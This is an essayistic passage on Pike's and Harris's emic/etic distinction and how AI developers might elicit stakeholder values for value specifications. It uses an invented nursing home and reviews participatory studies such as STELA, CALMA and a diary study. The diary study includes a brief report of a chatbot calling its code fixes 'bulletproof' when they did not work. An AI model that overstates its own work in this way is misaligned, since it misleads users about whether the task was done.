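# Emic and etic perspectives in eliciting stakeholder values for AI specifications

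## The insider's view, the outsider's view and what a value specification is

An emic account describes a practice or value in the terms and distinctions of the people who live with it. An etic account describes it in terms that an outside investigator brings, often to compare groups. The American linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in 1954, and researchers in anthropology, psychology and education have used and disputed them ever since. The distinction is useful to people who write value specifications, which are documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Before they begin, these writers sometimes ask stakeholders what they value. (A stakeholder is anyone who stands to gain or lose by the system, whether or not they use it or are consulted.) The writers then have to decide how much of what they heard to keep in the stakeholders' terms and how much to recast in their own.

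An invented nursing home has 80 residents, 40 care workers and 5 managers. Six of the residents speak the home's main language poorly. The home is about to give residents a conversational assistant, a program they can talk to in their rooms, and the people there must decide whether it may tell staff what residents say to it. Residents call this "being reported on", while managers call it "safety monitoring". Both phrases describe the same event, in which a resident mentions at night that she nearly fell and a care worker reads about it in the morning. Whoever writes the rule takes the managers' side by writing that the assistant "supports safety monitoring", quite possibly without noticing, and the residents' side by writing about "reporting on residents". Nobody in the home uses a neutral-sounding phrase like "disclosure of conversational content".

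### From speech sounds to behaviour

Pike came to the problem through fieldwork. Headland (2004), in *Kenneth Lee Pike*, recounts that when the young linguist went to live among the Mixtec people of southern Mexico in 1935, neither he nor his hosts spoke Spanish, so he had to learn their language without a shared one. A linguist in that position cannot know in advance which differences between sounds matter, so it is sensible to write them all down and work out which ones matter afterwards.

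Phonetics is the study of speech sounds in any language, using a notation that lets trained people record every difference they can hear or measure. Phonemics is the study of which differences the speakers of one language use to tell words apart. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) gives the example of r and l, which English speakers use to tell "rip" from "lip". A Scottish r and a London r sound quite different, but "great" is the same word with either one.

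The letter p shows how the insider's and outsider's views can differ. In the English word "paper", the first p comes with a small puff of air, called aspiration, and the second comes with little or none, so a phonetician writes down two sounds. Instruments can't show whether speakers also treat them as two, so a linguist swaps one for the other and asks a native speaker whether the word has changed. In English it has not, though "paper" with the puffs in the wrong places sounds a little foreign. In Hindi the same swap gives a different word, since *pal* means "moment" and *phal*, with the puff, means "fruit". The phonetic record lists the same two sounds for both languages, while the phonemic account has one p for English and two for Hindi.

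Only the native speaker can judge whether the word has changed, but the speaker need not know the rule. Most English speakers have never noticed the puff of air. The anthropologist Marvin Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, uses the two p's of "paper" to warn that a linguist cannot rely on speakers to analyse their own speech consciously. So an investigator works out an emic account from people's judgements, and a transcript of their opinions is only raw material for it. A resident of the nursing home may have no theory of confidentiality but still be quite sure that the night nurse can be told about a fall and the resident's son can't.

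Pike took "emic" and "etic" from "phonemic" and "phonetic" and applied them to everything people do. In one of his examples, which Mostowlansky and Rota repeat, two members of a parliament make the same statement, one to get a bill passed and the other to delay it. A recording would show two identical events, but the speakers are doing different things, and an account that leaves out their purposes misses that. Similarly, Pike said that a family having breakfast together is doing more than eating at the same time.

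### Pike against Harris

Pike treated the etic description as a starting point. An investigator arrives with a ready-made set of categories, applies them, and keeps correcting them until they are those of the people under study. According to the passages that Harris quotes, Pike thought this replacement could be complete in principle, though probably never in practice. He compared the two standpoints to the paired pictures of a stereoscope, which give depth only together, but the emic system was the result he wanted.

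Harris looked for the economic and ecological causes of what people do, in a programme he called cultural materialism, and he saw no reason why people's own accounts of themselves should include those causes. For him, emic statements depend on distinctions that the actors find meaningful or appropriate, while etic statements depend on distinctions "judged appropriate by the community of scientific observers". An etic account could therefore be right even if every informant rejected it.

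Harris's work on cattle in southern India, as Mostowlansky and Rota report it, shows why the difference between insiders' and outsiders' views mattered to him. Farmers said they fed and treated male and female calves alike, but the figures showed that male calves were much more likely to die. Hindu norms forbade the slaughter of cattle, and the farmers had no use for male draught animals. Harris concluded that the farmers were culling male calves by pulling them away from their mothers' teats, and explaining the deaths to themselves by saying that males were weaker.

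Harris also wrote that one has to talk to people to learn what they think. In a small Brazilian town, he noticed children going to school in a single shoe. The children and their parents told him that two shoes were better, but that brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money. An observer who didn't ask might have guessed that the children liked going barefoot. Harris also denied that etic facts were more real than emic ones; he held only that they often explained more.

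Pike and Harris debated the distinction in Phoenix in 1988, before some 600 anthropologists, for four and a half hours. Headland, a former student of Pike's who moderated, remembers the exchange as vigorous but cordial. Pike argued, as he had since 1954, that scholars' categories are just the emic categories of one more community. Harris replied that in that case the word "etic" would have to go, and with it all hope of a science of social life. He granted that scientists' categories were the emics of a community, but he considered them a special kind because they served to build a general and comparative theory that others could test.

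Neither Pike nor Harris won the argument. Salovesh, who had talked at length with both, concluded in a mailing-list post, *Emic and etic?* (2000), that they could never have agreed because Harris did not understand what linguists do. That seems too harsh on Harris and on imitative accounts of the quarrel. Harris's 1976 article explains the phoneme test well, but he rejected Pike's assumption that researchers should always look for the actors' own distinctions.

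The example of the calves is a fair warning to anyone writing rules for an AI system. Suppose the managers of the nursing home sincerely say that monitoring serves only safety, but a count of the messages shows that most concern complaints about staff. Interviews with the managers would not have revealed that. But Harris defended etic categories by what they contribute to explanation and prediction, and a value specification states how a system ought to behave, without predicting anything. A developer's list of types of harm may be very useful, but it has not passed Harris's test. It fits Pike's description better, as the working vocabulary of one more community.

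### How the words came to mean "insider" and "outsider"

Most people who use the terms today mean something looser than either man did. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, "emic" survived in anthropology as a casual word for the standpoint of the people a researcher talks to, "etic" largely disappeared along with Harris's programme, and other disciplines adopted both words for their own purposes. By 1990 Headland had collected a list of the contrasts that writers had equated with emic and etic. Olive (2014) quotes it in *Reflecting on the Tensions Between Emic and Etic Perspectives in Life History*: verbal against nonverbal, subjective knowledge against scientific knowledge, private against public, even good against bad.

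Researchers came to equate emic with insider and etic with outsider. The book that came out of the Phoenix debate was already subtitled *The Insider/Outsider Debate*. Darling (2016), in *Outsider Indigenous Research*, uses the terms this way when she describes balancing etic and emic approaches to bring more "insider perspectives" into research by an outsider.

"Insider" and "outsider" sort people, whereas Pike's terms "emic" and "etic" sort accounts by the distinctions they draw. For that reason Sutcliffe, in *The Insider/Outsider Debate*, a later collection on the study of religion, argues that emic and etic make the stronger research tool and calls the insider/outsider pair vague. An insider can give an etic account. In an example Harris takes from studies of social networks, informants who name the people who matter to them give an emic description, and informants who try to recall everyone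 they dealt with, important or not, give an etic one. Nor is an outsider's account necessarily etic. According to a University of Hawaii teaching page, most people from outside a culture have only an ethnocentric view of it, in which they interpret other people's behaviour by their own customs.

Olive found that belonging to a group does not give a researcher the emic view of it. He interviewed six students who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer, and as a gay man he expected to understand them from within. He started with a five-stage model of how people come to accept such an identity, which his own life had followed closely, including a stage of intense pride after coming out. Five of the six students had never gone through anything he could clearly call a pride stage. One described his peers' usual reaction as "Oh, you're gay. Who cares?" Olive concluded that he had mistaken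 an etic scheme for emic understanding and applied it to younger people. Six interviews are too few to show how common pride is among students, but they do show how easily an insider can mistake his own memories for other insiders' experience. A company runs the same risk when it asks its one employee with an elderly mother to speak for nursing-home residents.

Beals, Kidman and Funaki, three researchers in Aotearoa New Zealand, have a more serious complaint about how the terms have drifted. Pike meant the two standpoints to complement each other. In the research writing that they and their students work with, "etic" has come to stand for the academy and its settler-colonial habits, and "emic" for the lives of the marginalised people whom the academy studies. The terms now name social positions, and a researcher from a marginalised community has to occupy both. Two of the three are Māori,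 and they describe the consequences partly from their own lives. The Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith, whom they discuss, found that her white colleagues treated her as an insider who could deliver the emic view, while some Māori communities treated her as an outsider because she came from a university. One of the three wrote to the council of her home town about its use of public money. The mayor replied that he was disappointed she had left the town's working-class culture behind to study for degrees that nobody there needed.

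They refuse to choose. They take up the term "edgewalking", from the writer Nina Krebs, for people who stay true to their own tradition while taking part in mainstream life. They argue that a researcher in this position can speak to the centre and also question its claim to be the centre. Their evidence is their own testimony and that of other scholars, so it doesn't show how many researchers have such experiences, but the mechanism they describe is clear enough without a survey.

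Going back to Pike's usage would remove part of the difficulty. If emic and etic describe accounts, people don't have to prove they are real insiders to write an emic account or give up their origins to write an etic one. This change would do little about the inequality behind the complaint, because universities (or AI companies) would still decide whose account counts as knowledge and whose as material.

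### Two misunderstandings

Powerful people have emic views too, although anyone who associates "emic" with the margins may easily take it to mean "less powerful". Harris mentions that an anthropologist can elicit rules from officials as well as from their workers, and from landowners as well as from peasants. "Safety monitoring" is a native phrase of the nursing home's managers. It comes with distinctions that residents may never draw, such as between an incident and a complaint or between a fall and a near miss. AI developers have their own native terms, such as "refusal" for when a model declines to answer. An interviewer should be as curious about this vocabulary as about the residents', and should not treat it as a plain description of the facts merely because it is printed on the forms.

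The word "constructivist" causes a different problem. The evaluation theorists Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln call their approach constructivist inquiry. It has its own rule for weighing emic against etic views and its own procedure for negotiating between groups. By "construction" they mean the way a person or group makes sense of a situation, including what they think is at stake in it. Guba and Lincoln study and negotiate these constructions without claiming that there is an objective truth behind them.

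Moral philosophers also use "constructivism" for a theory of what makes moral claims true. Metaethical constructivism, usually associated with John Rawls and Christine Korsgaard, holds roughly that a claim such as "one ought to keep a confidence" is true because people who reasoned properly from a suitable standpoint would accept it. Someone can use Guba and Lincoln's procedures without believing this. A metaethical constructivist also need not think that an agreement in the nursing home makes anything right, because under the theory, only acceptance by people reasoning under specified conditions matters, and tired residents and hurried managers may not meet those conditions.

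### What a value specification looks like

A value specification may be a text or a set of data. The most general form is a constitution, a set of principles in prose that developers can use to train a model, for instance by having it criticise and revise its own answers against them. Anthropic calls its document on how its Claude models should behave a constitution, and OpenAI calls its counterpart the Model Spec. Other specifications consist of narrower rules, such as "if a resident mentions a fall, tell the nurse on duty". A scoring rubric sets out how many points graders, human or automatic, should give an answer. It might deduct two points whenever the assistant passes on something a resident asked it to keep private. A list of evaluation criteria defines what a finished system must do to pass a test. A specification can also be a data set of paired answers with the preferred one marked.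 Such a data set need not contain any stated principles, and a reader has to infer the values from the choices.

These forms differ in how much room they leave for people's own terms. The writer of a prose principle can use a phrase like "being reported on" and leave the model to work out what it covers. A rubric needs features that two graders will identify in the same way, which pushes its writer towards etic categories whether or not anyone has decided to prefer them.

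Employees of the company that trains the model normally write the general specification. Contractors often supply the preference data, following the company's guidelines. A firm that builds a product on the model then adds its own instructions, and a customer such as the nursing home may add a few more lines. The residents have a say only if one of these parties decides to ask them.

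## Choosing participants and recording their own accounts

If the nursing home does decide to ask, someone, probably a manager, has to choose whom to invite before any of those people have described the assistant in their own words. That choice is the first outside judgement in the process. Working out whom a system affects takes more effort than finding encouragement to invite widely. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts 26 organisations whose guidance favours giving affected communities a voice in the design of AI systems.

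### Who has a stake

Guba and Lincoln (2001), in *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation*, tell evaluators to look for a programme's "victims" as well as its "beneficiaries". Sponsors tend to list the beneficiaries. The nursing home's managers would probably name the residents, who should be safer, and the care workers, who will have fewer surprises in the morning. They might not think of a care worker whom a resident complains about to the assistant at night, or a daughter whose quarrel with her mother ends up in the staff's notes.

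Guba and Lincoln want stakeholders to define in their own terms what they have at stake, whether that is money, status, power, face, opportunity or something else. The evaluator and the client can add their definitions but can't replace anyone else's. A manager may assume that residents are concerned about privacy, while one resident may be afraid that if staff hear about every stumble, they will move her to a floor with more supervision, away from her friends. A rule that keeps her conversations from outsiders would protect her privacy in the usual sense but wouldn't address that fear.

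The first list of stakeholders will almost certainly be incomplete, so the search should continue throughout the evaluation. In the third interview, a resident may mention that she talks to the assistant about her visiting hairdresser, who therefore has a stake that nobody had noticed. The evaluator needs to reserve some time and money to include people identified this late.

Some people choose not to take part, for instance because they fear retaliation from someone with more power. Guba and Lincoln still want these people's position in the inquiry, so the evaluator has to reconstruct it from other well-informed people, documents, or traces of earlier conflicts such as court cases. For a care worker who is afraid to criticise the managers, the sources might be old complaints or a former colleague who now works elsewhere. The result is an outsider's guess at an insider's view, so the record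 should label it as a guess and list its sources. A detailed enough reconstruction can also expose the person who wanted to stay hidden, because it will fit only one of 40 care workers. The evaluator can't promise complete secrecy either, because evaluators lack the legal privilege that lawyers, clergy and doctors have.

A developer could try to find the quiet residents by having a language model sort through the assistant's conversation logs and list what residents worry about. Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) argue in *REConnect* that automated methods like this under-represent less vocal people and can't detect old mistrust or the informal influence that some members of a community have over others. They draw on 26 community software projects in Nepal and Canada, which lasted from four months to about three years. The projects show what slow, personal contact can achieve, but Damian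 and colleagues did not compare it with an automated method, so their claim about automated methods rests on reasoning and earlier literature. The reasoning seems right for the nursing home, because the logs would contain most from residents who enjoy talking to the assistant and nothing from those who avoid it for fear of being reported on.

One of Guba and Lincoln's conditions works against their inclusive aim. They require every participant to have a minimal competence to communicate, and they acknowledge that this may exclude children, people with cognitive disabilities and people with psychosis. In a nursing home it could exclude many residents with dementia, who are also the least able to check what the assistant passes on about them. Negotiation does require people to follow one another's arguments. But a resident who would be lost in a long group discussion may still make it clear,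 alone with a care worker she knows, that she doesn't want her son told about a fall. It makes sense to require the competence to negotiate only of those who will negotiate, and to collect accounts from everyone who can give one in any form. The condition shouldn't exclude the six residents who speak the home's main language poorly, since they can communicate well enough with anyone who speaks their own languages.

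### Ulrich's boundary questions

Anyone planning or evaluating something must decide what and whom to take into account. The Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich calls this a boundary judgement, and since the 1980s he has urged planners to state these judgements openly and question them. His questions fall into four groups: who benefits, who decides, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for those affected but not involved. He asks each question both about how things are and about how they ought to be.

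In the nursing home, the managers would say that the residents benefit, but the company that sells the assistant also benefits. The managers decide, and the second version of the question is whether residents ought to have a veto over what information leaves their rooms. The managers have incident statistics and the company has technical documentation, but a night care worker may be the only person who knows which residents will stop talking once they learn that the assistant passes information on.

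The question about those who are not involved is the hardest. It covers residents whose dementia is too advanced for an interview, relatives and visitors whom residents talk about, and everyone who will move in next year. Nobody can interview future residents, who will live under the rule without having had a say in it. An advocate from outside the home or a person on the waiting list might speak for them, and the group can give that person a seat and the explicit task of asking how each proposal would look to a newcomer.

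Torres Cuello, in *Developing a Systemic Program Evaluation Methodology*, builds this kind of questioning into Guba and Lincoln's procedure. She finds that they consider people's interests and values but never require evaluators to examine how the evaluation's boundaries were drawn, so she adds steps for that. She also argues that evaluators aren't neutral facilitators, because they have interests and blind spots like everyone else, and that they should question their own assumptions as well as the stakeholders'. She proposes the extra steps without testing them, so her article doesn't show whether they change who gets invited.

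Torres Cuello also explains that concerns outside the boundary stay on file, so participants can take them up later in the evaluation or in a future one. Waiting is reasonable for a concern but less reassuring for a person who is left out, since a 93-year-old resident may not be alive by then.

### Filling twelve seats

Even with a good list, only a few people can talk together in one room. Guba and Lincoln work with circles of 10 to 12 people. Organisers can choose participants by lot or set a quota for each category of people. They can also choose people who have an experience that the inquiry needs, which researchers call purposive sampling.

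Drawing lots seems the fairest, but it treats small groups badly. Suppose the home draws 12 names from all 125 people. The chance that the first name is not one of the six residents with a poor command of the language is 119 in 125. If it isn't, the chance for the next name is 118 in 124, and so on down to 108 in 114 for the last seat. The chance of missing all six is the product of these twelve fractions:

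119/125 × 118/124 × … × 108/114 ≈ 0.54

So the draw leaves out all six members of the group about 54% of the time. In another 36% of draws, only one of them gets a seat, and she has to make herself heard among eleven people who speak the language of the meeting better than she does. The same draw misses all five managers 60% of the time, but managers have other ways to make their views known.

| How the home fills the seats | Residents | Care workers | Managers | Chance that none of the six gets a seat |
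|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot from all 125 people | 7.7 on average | 3.8 on average | 0.5 on average | 54% |
| Quotas in proportion to numbers, then by lot | 8 | 4 | 0 | 52% |
| The same, with one seat moved from residents to managers | 7 | 4 | 1 | 57% |
| A separate circle of residents, by lot | 12 | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Two seats reserved for the six, the rest by quota and lot | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0% |

Quotas help only the categories the organiser thought of. A quota by role hardly changes the chance of drawing any of the six, and giving the managers a seat slightly lowers it. A separate circle for residents, which Guba and Lincoln recommend as a starting point, still misses all six more than a third of the time. The home would have to draw 49 people to bring the risk of missing them all below 5% by lot alone.

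Drawing lots does stop an organiser from inviting only agreeable people, and a large random sample can show how common a view is. Twelve people are too few to show that, however the organiser chooses them, so it matters more to include people with the relevant experiences. Guba and Lincoln likewise want participants whose viewpoints differ widely. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) points to Diverse Voices panels as a targeted alternative to fully public deliberation. These panels bring members of marginalised groups into existing policy-making. The paper also recommends paying participants, so that a project doesn't simply extract their knowledge. In the nursing home, the project would have to pay for someone to cover the care workers' shifts as well.

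Targeted selection requires the organiser to divide people into groups before hearing how they divide themselves, which is a particular drawback for anyone who wants an emic account. "Residents with a poor command of the main language", for example, is an administrator's category. The six residents in it may come from four countries and have nothing else in common, and residents may think the real division is between those who have visitors and those who don't. The organiser has to start with some etic category, but can give later seats to people on both sides of a division that emerges in the first interviews.

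Researchers can also rely partly on participants to say which community they belong to. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, selected people who identified with the community, had lived in its region, and spoke its language natively or regularly. It recruited them through local collaborators and community networks.

The first contact is very important when recruiting through networks. Darling, an American researcher who studied everyday problem-solving in a Maya village in Yucatán, looked for someone with strong ties to both the most vulnerable people and local leaders. She found a young woman from a poor family who was one of the few Indigenous people of her age there with a university degree. Through her and later contacts, Darling reached a factory worker, a cilantro farmer, a nurse and a moto-taxi driver, among others. Because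 a chain of introductions easily stays inside one circle of friends, she recruited five more insiders from separate families and networks. Her first contact also had to be assertive enough to tell her when she was wrong, which would rule out, for example, a care worker on probation.

### Questions that suggest their answers

After choosing the participants, the organiser can still influence what they say. A question, example or label can make some answers come to mind more readily than others, an effect called priming. If an interviewer asks residents how important privacy is to them, most will say that it is important, and the interviewer will learn little. An open question lets the person answering choose the topic. Diverse Voices panels use questions such as "What do you do currently?", and in the nursing home an interviewer might ask a resident to describe the last time she told someone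 something at night.

Darling ran into both problems. She began by asking villagers how they used maths in everyday life, but gradually shifted to asking how they improvised, because "using math" was too narrow for the ways they solved problems. Later she gave 62 pupils a practical task and asked whether they had liked it. All 62 wrote that they had, but having watched them, she doubted it. Two pupils who advised her explained that nobody would admit on paper to disliking it. After she reworded the question for a second task, positive and negative answers were about equal.

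The pupils may also have liked the second task less, so the wording need not account for the whole change. With the adults, Darling was by then asking how they improvised. She had good reason to, because in her first days there she had watched village children invent their own rules for hopscotch. But the question could still have primed their answers, and one of her main findings was that villagers approach problems with an improvisational mindset.

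Darling advises outside researchers to write their notes in the local language, so that insiders can read them and help decide how to label what people said. For the nursing home, this means interviewing the six residents in their own languages and keeping their original words beside the translation. Otherwise an interpreter may change "telling on me" to "monitoring" without anyone noticing.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to record people's accounts of what they want instead of asking them directly which rules they want. When people judge a rule, they combine what they want to happen with a prediction of what the rule would make the system do, and the prediction may be wrong. A resident who votes for "always tell the nurse about pain" may want quick help with serious pain and not realise that the nurse will also hear about every stiff knee. Her account of what she wants is evidence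 that no one else can supply, but she is probably no better than anyone else at predicting how a language model will apply a sentence.

Concrete examples avoid this problem, but someone has to choose them. In the South Asian study *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), participants helped choose them by suggesting prompts for a text-to-image program in a first focus group and a survey. The researchers combined the suggestions into a set of prompts, and three weeks later the participants discussed the resulting images. More often, developers choose the prompts, as OpenAI did when it compared its Model Spec with the public's judgements.

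### Rules from chosen dialogues

An early attempt to derive chatbot rules from focus groups shows how much depends on the choice of participants. In *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues describe this work, which they did at Google DeepMind between December 2022 and March 2023. They recruited 44 people in the United States from four historically marginalised groups: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. All had to speak fluent English. Each took part in one of eight 90-minute online sessions and received $150.

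Before the participants arrived, four outside experts had listed themes of hateful or demeaning speech against each group. The researchers turned these themes into instructions for a language model, which produced hundreds of conversations per theme in which one chatbot tried to provoke another. They selected 6 to 10 of these conversations for each session, leaving out anything blatantly toxic or obviously harmless, and edited some. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, gave their reasons, discussed the answers as a group and rated them again.

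Two of the researchers then turned the comments into rules. When a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They sorted the resulting 38 rules into ten categories and compared them with rules developers had written for the chatbots Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. A rule could fall into several categories, so the percentages are shares of all category assignments. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% of the assignments for the participants' rules, compared with 31% for Claude, 38% for Sparrow and 73% for Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21%, compared with 0% for Claude and Llama 2 and 4% for Sparrow. Participants also wanted sources and context. One objected that an answer about the digital divide ignored that state administrations "don't provide the same services to black schools".

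The comparison is out of date, since the developers' rules are from 2022 and 2023, but its method is still instructive because the preselected dialogues limit some findings more than others. None of the participants' rules concerned human rights such as privacy, while several of Claude's did. But the participants spent their sessions on dialogues that the researchers had picked for subtle bias, which gave them little occasion to mention privacy, so the difference doesn't show that they cared less about it. The choice of dialogues may also partly explain their demand for impartiality. Their requests for sources and fuller explanations are better evidence of what they cared about, because they had come to discuss demeaning speech and raised these points anyway.

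Bergman and colleagues made some effort to correct the selection. They held two sessions with each group, asked participants in the first what was missing from the themes, and used the answers to prepare the second. They also acknowledge that discussing preselected dialogues must have left gaps, and that participants did not propose rules or have to agree on any.

The researchers' own view entered again when they wrote the rules. Notes from three groups had each led to a rule against making assumptions about the user. The version from the women's group was against "too many" assumptions, but after the researchers merged the three, the rule forbade the chatbot to assume any qualities the user had not stated. The merged rule is stricter, and a chatbot that follows it may be tiresome to talk to. Experts, rather than the participants themselves, checked the rules against the participants' statements.

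STELA's language requirement narrowed the emic view further. Latina/o/x and Southeast Asian people who don't speak fluent English may well have different complaints about an English-speaking chatbot from those who do. *Toward Cultural Alignment* instead required participants to use the community's own language. STELA's criteria would have excluded the six nursing home residents even if the draw had picked them.

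Later work has given the community a share in creating the categories. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which cites STELA as a forerunner, describes Samiksha, a method for testing healthcare chatbots. Community members and specialists create its evaluation categories together.

### Labels that participants write

Participants can also do the labelling themselves. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, criticise earlier studies for priming people with curated examples and ready-made labels. They wanted each community to produce its own axes, the qualities on which people would judge a model, such as how well it cites its sources. They tried this with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, all US citizens, and 15 working professionals from India, all of whom spoke English well. The proposed system was a history assistant for secondary-school pupils.

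The researchers first taught the method with examples from an unrelated field to avoid suggesting answers. Participants then talked to the model about whatever they liked and coded the conversations by attaching their own short labels to passages and then sorting the labels into categories. Everyone also coded a small set of shared conversations. Finally, each group of participants met to define the qualities that mattered most.

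MIT students described the same short answer about Thanksgiving as "factual", "dry", "incomplete", "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". A scale from harmful to harmless would have captured almost none of this variation.

Both groups often wrote "bias", but according to Soni and colleagues they meant different things by it. The Indian professionals emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the MIT students emphasised racial bias and cultural framing. A developer who only counted the word would have thought the groups agreed. The difference is one of emphasis, however, because the published example labels overlap considerably. People in both groups wrote "colonial bias", and one of the MIT labels was "religious bias". The students had also asked the model about the assassination of Malcolm X and the American South, while the professionals had asked about colonial rule and Kashmir.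 Conversations about Kashmir would give the professionals more religious bias to label even if both groups meant the same thing by "bias".

After the group discussions, neither final list had an axis called "bias". The MIT group chose six axes, including "cultural context", which covers whether the model shows how events affected different groups and separates minority from majority perspectives. The Indian group chose eleven, one of which was "inclusive", meaning that the model should cover key perspectives such as those of coloniser and colonised. Anyone who had to write a rule would find these definitions much more useful than the word "bias" alone.

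Soni and colleagues reduced their influence on the labels but did not remove it. They chose the shared conversations and wrote the instructions for the model, and the printed instructions describe the pupils as studying history in India. At first, participants produced labels such as "summary" and "introduction". The researchers regarded these as a failure of training and changed the training until more value-like labels appeared. This was sensible, because nobody can write a specification from the word "introduction", but it meant the researchers had decided what counts as a value. They also arranged the labels for the discussion on a digital map, with words of similar meaning close together, which suggested groupings before the participants had discussed them.

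The study was a pilot with unrepresentative samples, and men were over-represented in both groups. Only 6 of the MIT students joined their final discussion, which was held in person, while 12 of the Indian professionals met online and lost time to technical problems. These differences may have affected the length of each group's list. The MIT participants found the discussion helped them reach consensus, but the Indian participants were divided about it. Group discussion can also let the stronger speakers win, whatever labels people bring to it. Most importantly, the participants were neither history teachers nor secondary-school pupils, and Soni and colleagues say a real application should recruit both.

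### Diaries

A diary records an event soon after it happens, before a researcher has asked about it. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) gave digital diaries to 12 academic researchers who used language models in their work. For two weeks, the participants noted moments when an answer didn't fit the situation, recording what they had wanted, what the model had done, how they had reacted and how the interaction ended. They then met in four groups of three for workshops of about three hours, where they used the diary entries to work out what had been at stake for them.

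The investigators deliberately offered no list of values, and asked participants to stay close to the situation and avoid big words such as "fairness". Many entries concerned things that few lists of AI values would contain. One participant had asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another was planning research with people in mental distress, and the model suggested that her design would miss their experience unless she involved them in the middle of a crisis. A third was annoyed that ChatGPT called its code fixes "bulletproof" when they didn't work. A few participants had no complaints. The groups named values including research integrity, intellectual humility, sustainability and care for people. Some participants thought the right response to a bad fit was to stop using the model for that purpose.

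Participants worked without a list but still had plenty of guidance. Arzberger and colleagues defined "misalignment" for the diary and "value" for the workshop, with examples of what counted and what didn't. Each group stated its goal for a large language model (LLM) by filling in the blanks of a prepared sentence that began "We want an LLM that lets us". Participants then picked images that the investigators had already labelled, and designed controls from a kit of parts that included buttons and sliders, which appear in several of their designs. The study is therefore better evidence of what went wrong for these people, which they wrote down on their own, than of the tools they would like.

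Two of the investigators grouped the material into themes, working mainly from what participants had written and made and using the recordings of the discussions only to fill in gaps. The team acknowledges that they are academics studying academics, that most of them identify as White Europeans, and that their understanding of values comes mainly from scholarly debate. They recruited the participants through their own academic networks. Shared background helped them understand the entries, but it could also hide assumptions both sides shared, as Olive found when he interviewed students whose lives he thought he knew. Twelve participants are too few to show how common any of these complaints is, and although they were articulate, they often struggled to identify the value behind their annoyance with an answer.

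Nursing-home residents would need a different kind of diary. Some could dictate entries to a visitor, but not to the assistant, because the entries are about it. A diary also contains only what its writer notices. A resident can't see the message that the assistant sends to the night nurse, whereas an academic can see that a model has invented a source. The home would have to show the resident the message before she could write down what she thought of it.

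## Weighing participants' accounts against the investigator's view

The interviews and diaries from the nursing home contradict one another. A resident says the assistant tells on her, and a manager says it alerts staff to falls. The investigator, who has read the technical documentation and a good deal about privacy, suspects neither knows how it works. She has to decide how much weight to give each account, including her own.

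### What equal consideration requires

In *Competing Paradigms in Qualitative Research*, Guba and Lincoln (1994) compare the place that four schools of thought about research give to values. Positivists try to keep values out of an inquiry because they want findings that hold no matter who makes them. Guba and Lincoln object that this works against people with little power, whose "original (emic) constructions deserve equal consideration with those of other, more powerful audiences". They argue that these constructions also deserve equal consideration with the inquirer's own, which they label etic.

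On a natural reading, the investigator gives an account equal consideration if she records it in the speaker's own terms, asks for the reasons behind it, tests it by the standards she applies to everyone else's, and is prepared to change her conclusions because of it. How much weight the account then gets is a separate question. The philosopher Peter Singer makes the same distinction about people's interests in *Practical Ethics*. After an earthquake, a rescuer with two doses of morphine finds one person in agony with a crushed leg and another in slight pain from a gashed thigh. A rescuer who considers their pain equally gives both doses to the person with the crushed leg, because even the second dose relieves more pain there than it would for the other person.

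Equal weight means that accounts count the same in the result, but it is hard to say how to count them. If every person in the home counts the same, the residents have 64% of the weight, the care workers 32% and the managers 4%. If every group counts the same, each has a third, and one manager counts as much as 16 residents. If the investigator joins as a fourth party, she has a quarter of the weight, as much as all 80 residents together, which is unlikely to be what Guba and Lincoln meant.

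An investigator could also give the residents' account priority, accepting it over conflicting accounts unless someone produces a strong reason against it. A deferential investigator goes further and adopts their account without asking whether it is right. Suppose a resident complains that the assistant woke her at four in the morning, and a care worker shows that the new smoke detector did. An investigator who gives residents priority would accept the correction, while a deferential one would still report that the assistant woke her.

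As relativists about truth, Guba and Lincoln deny that any construction is truer than another in an absolute sense, but they think some are better informed or more sophisticated. Their process aims at a shared construction that improves on all the earlier ones, including the investigator's. This aim requires that the standing of any account can change during the process, so they are not asking the investigator to defer to participants' accounts.

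Guba and Lincoln's 2001 guidelines apply this principle by setting the order of work. Each group develops its own construction in its circle before the evaluator introduces hers, along with documents, observations and literature. Guba and Lincoln tell her to allot her construction "no special privilege". This order is sensible because people who hear the expert first will probably spend the meeting responding to her. It is also better for the evaluator to state her view than to hide it, because participants can then criticise it. In the nursing home, she might tell the residents that she thinks consent matters most. They might reply that they signed many consent forms on the day they moved in and can't remember any of them.

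Investigators may need to work harder to understand some participants' accounts than others in order to give them equal consideration. Olive interviewed six students about how they got through university, and two of the three young women brought up date rape without his asking. The subject was outside his topic, and as a man he felt badly equipped to understand it, but he thought that leaving it out might silence them. He worked closely with the women on their accounts and consulted three female colleagues during the interviews, the analysis and the writing.

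### Reasons to give less powerful people extra weight

Some philosophers offer reasons to give less powerful people more than equal consideration. These reasons concern what such people know, how others hear them and what others owe them.

The argument about knowledge comes from standpoint theory. Marxists held that workers could understand some things about an economy that owners missed. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* recounts, Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and others reworked this idea for women and, by extension, for other groups without social and economic privilege. Wylie, in *Standpoint Matters*, calls the theory's core an inversion thesis, which holds that people whom a social order marginalises may know some things better than the people it favours, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it. In a care home, for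 example, a resident who needs help to reach the toilet learns to tell from the footsteps which care worker is coming and what mood she is in, while the care worker can do her job without learning anything comparable about the resident.

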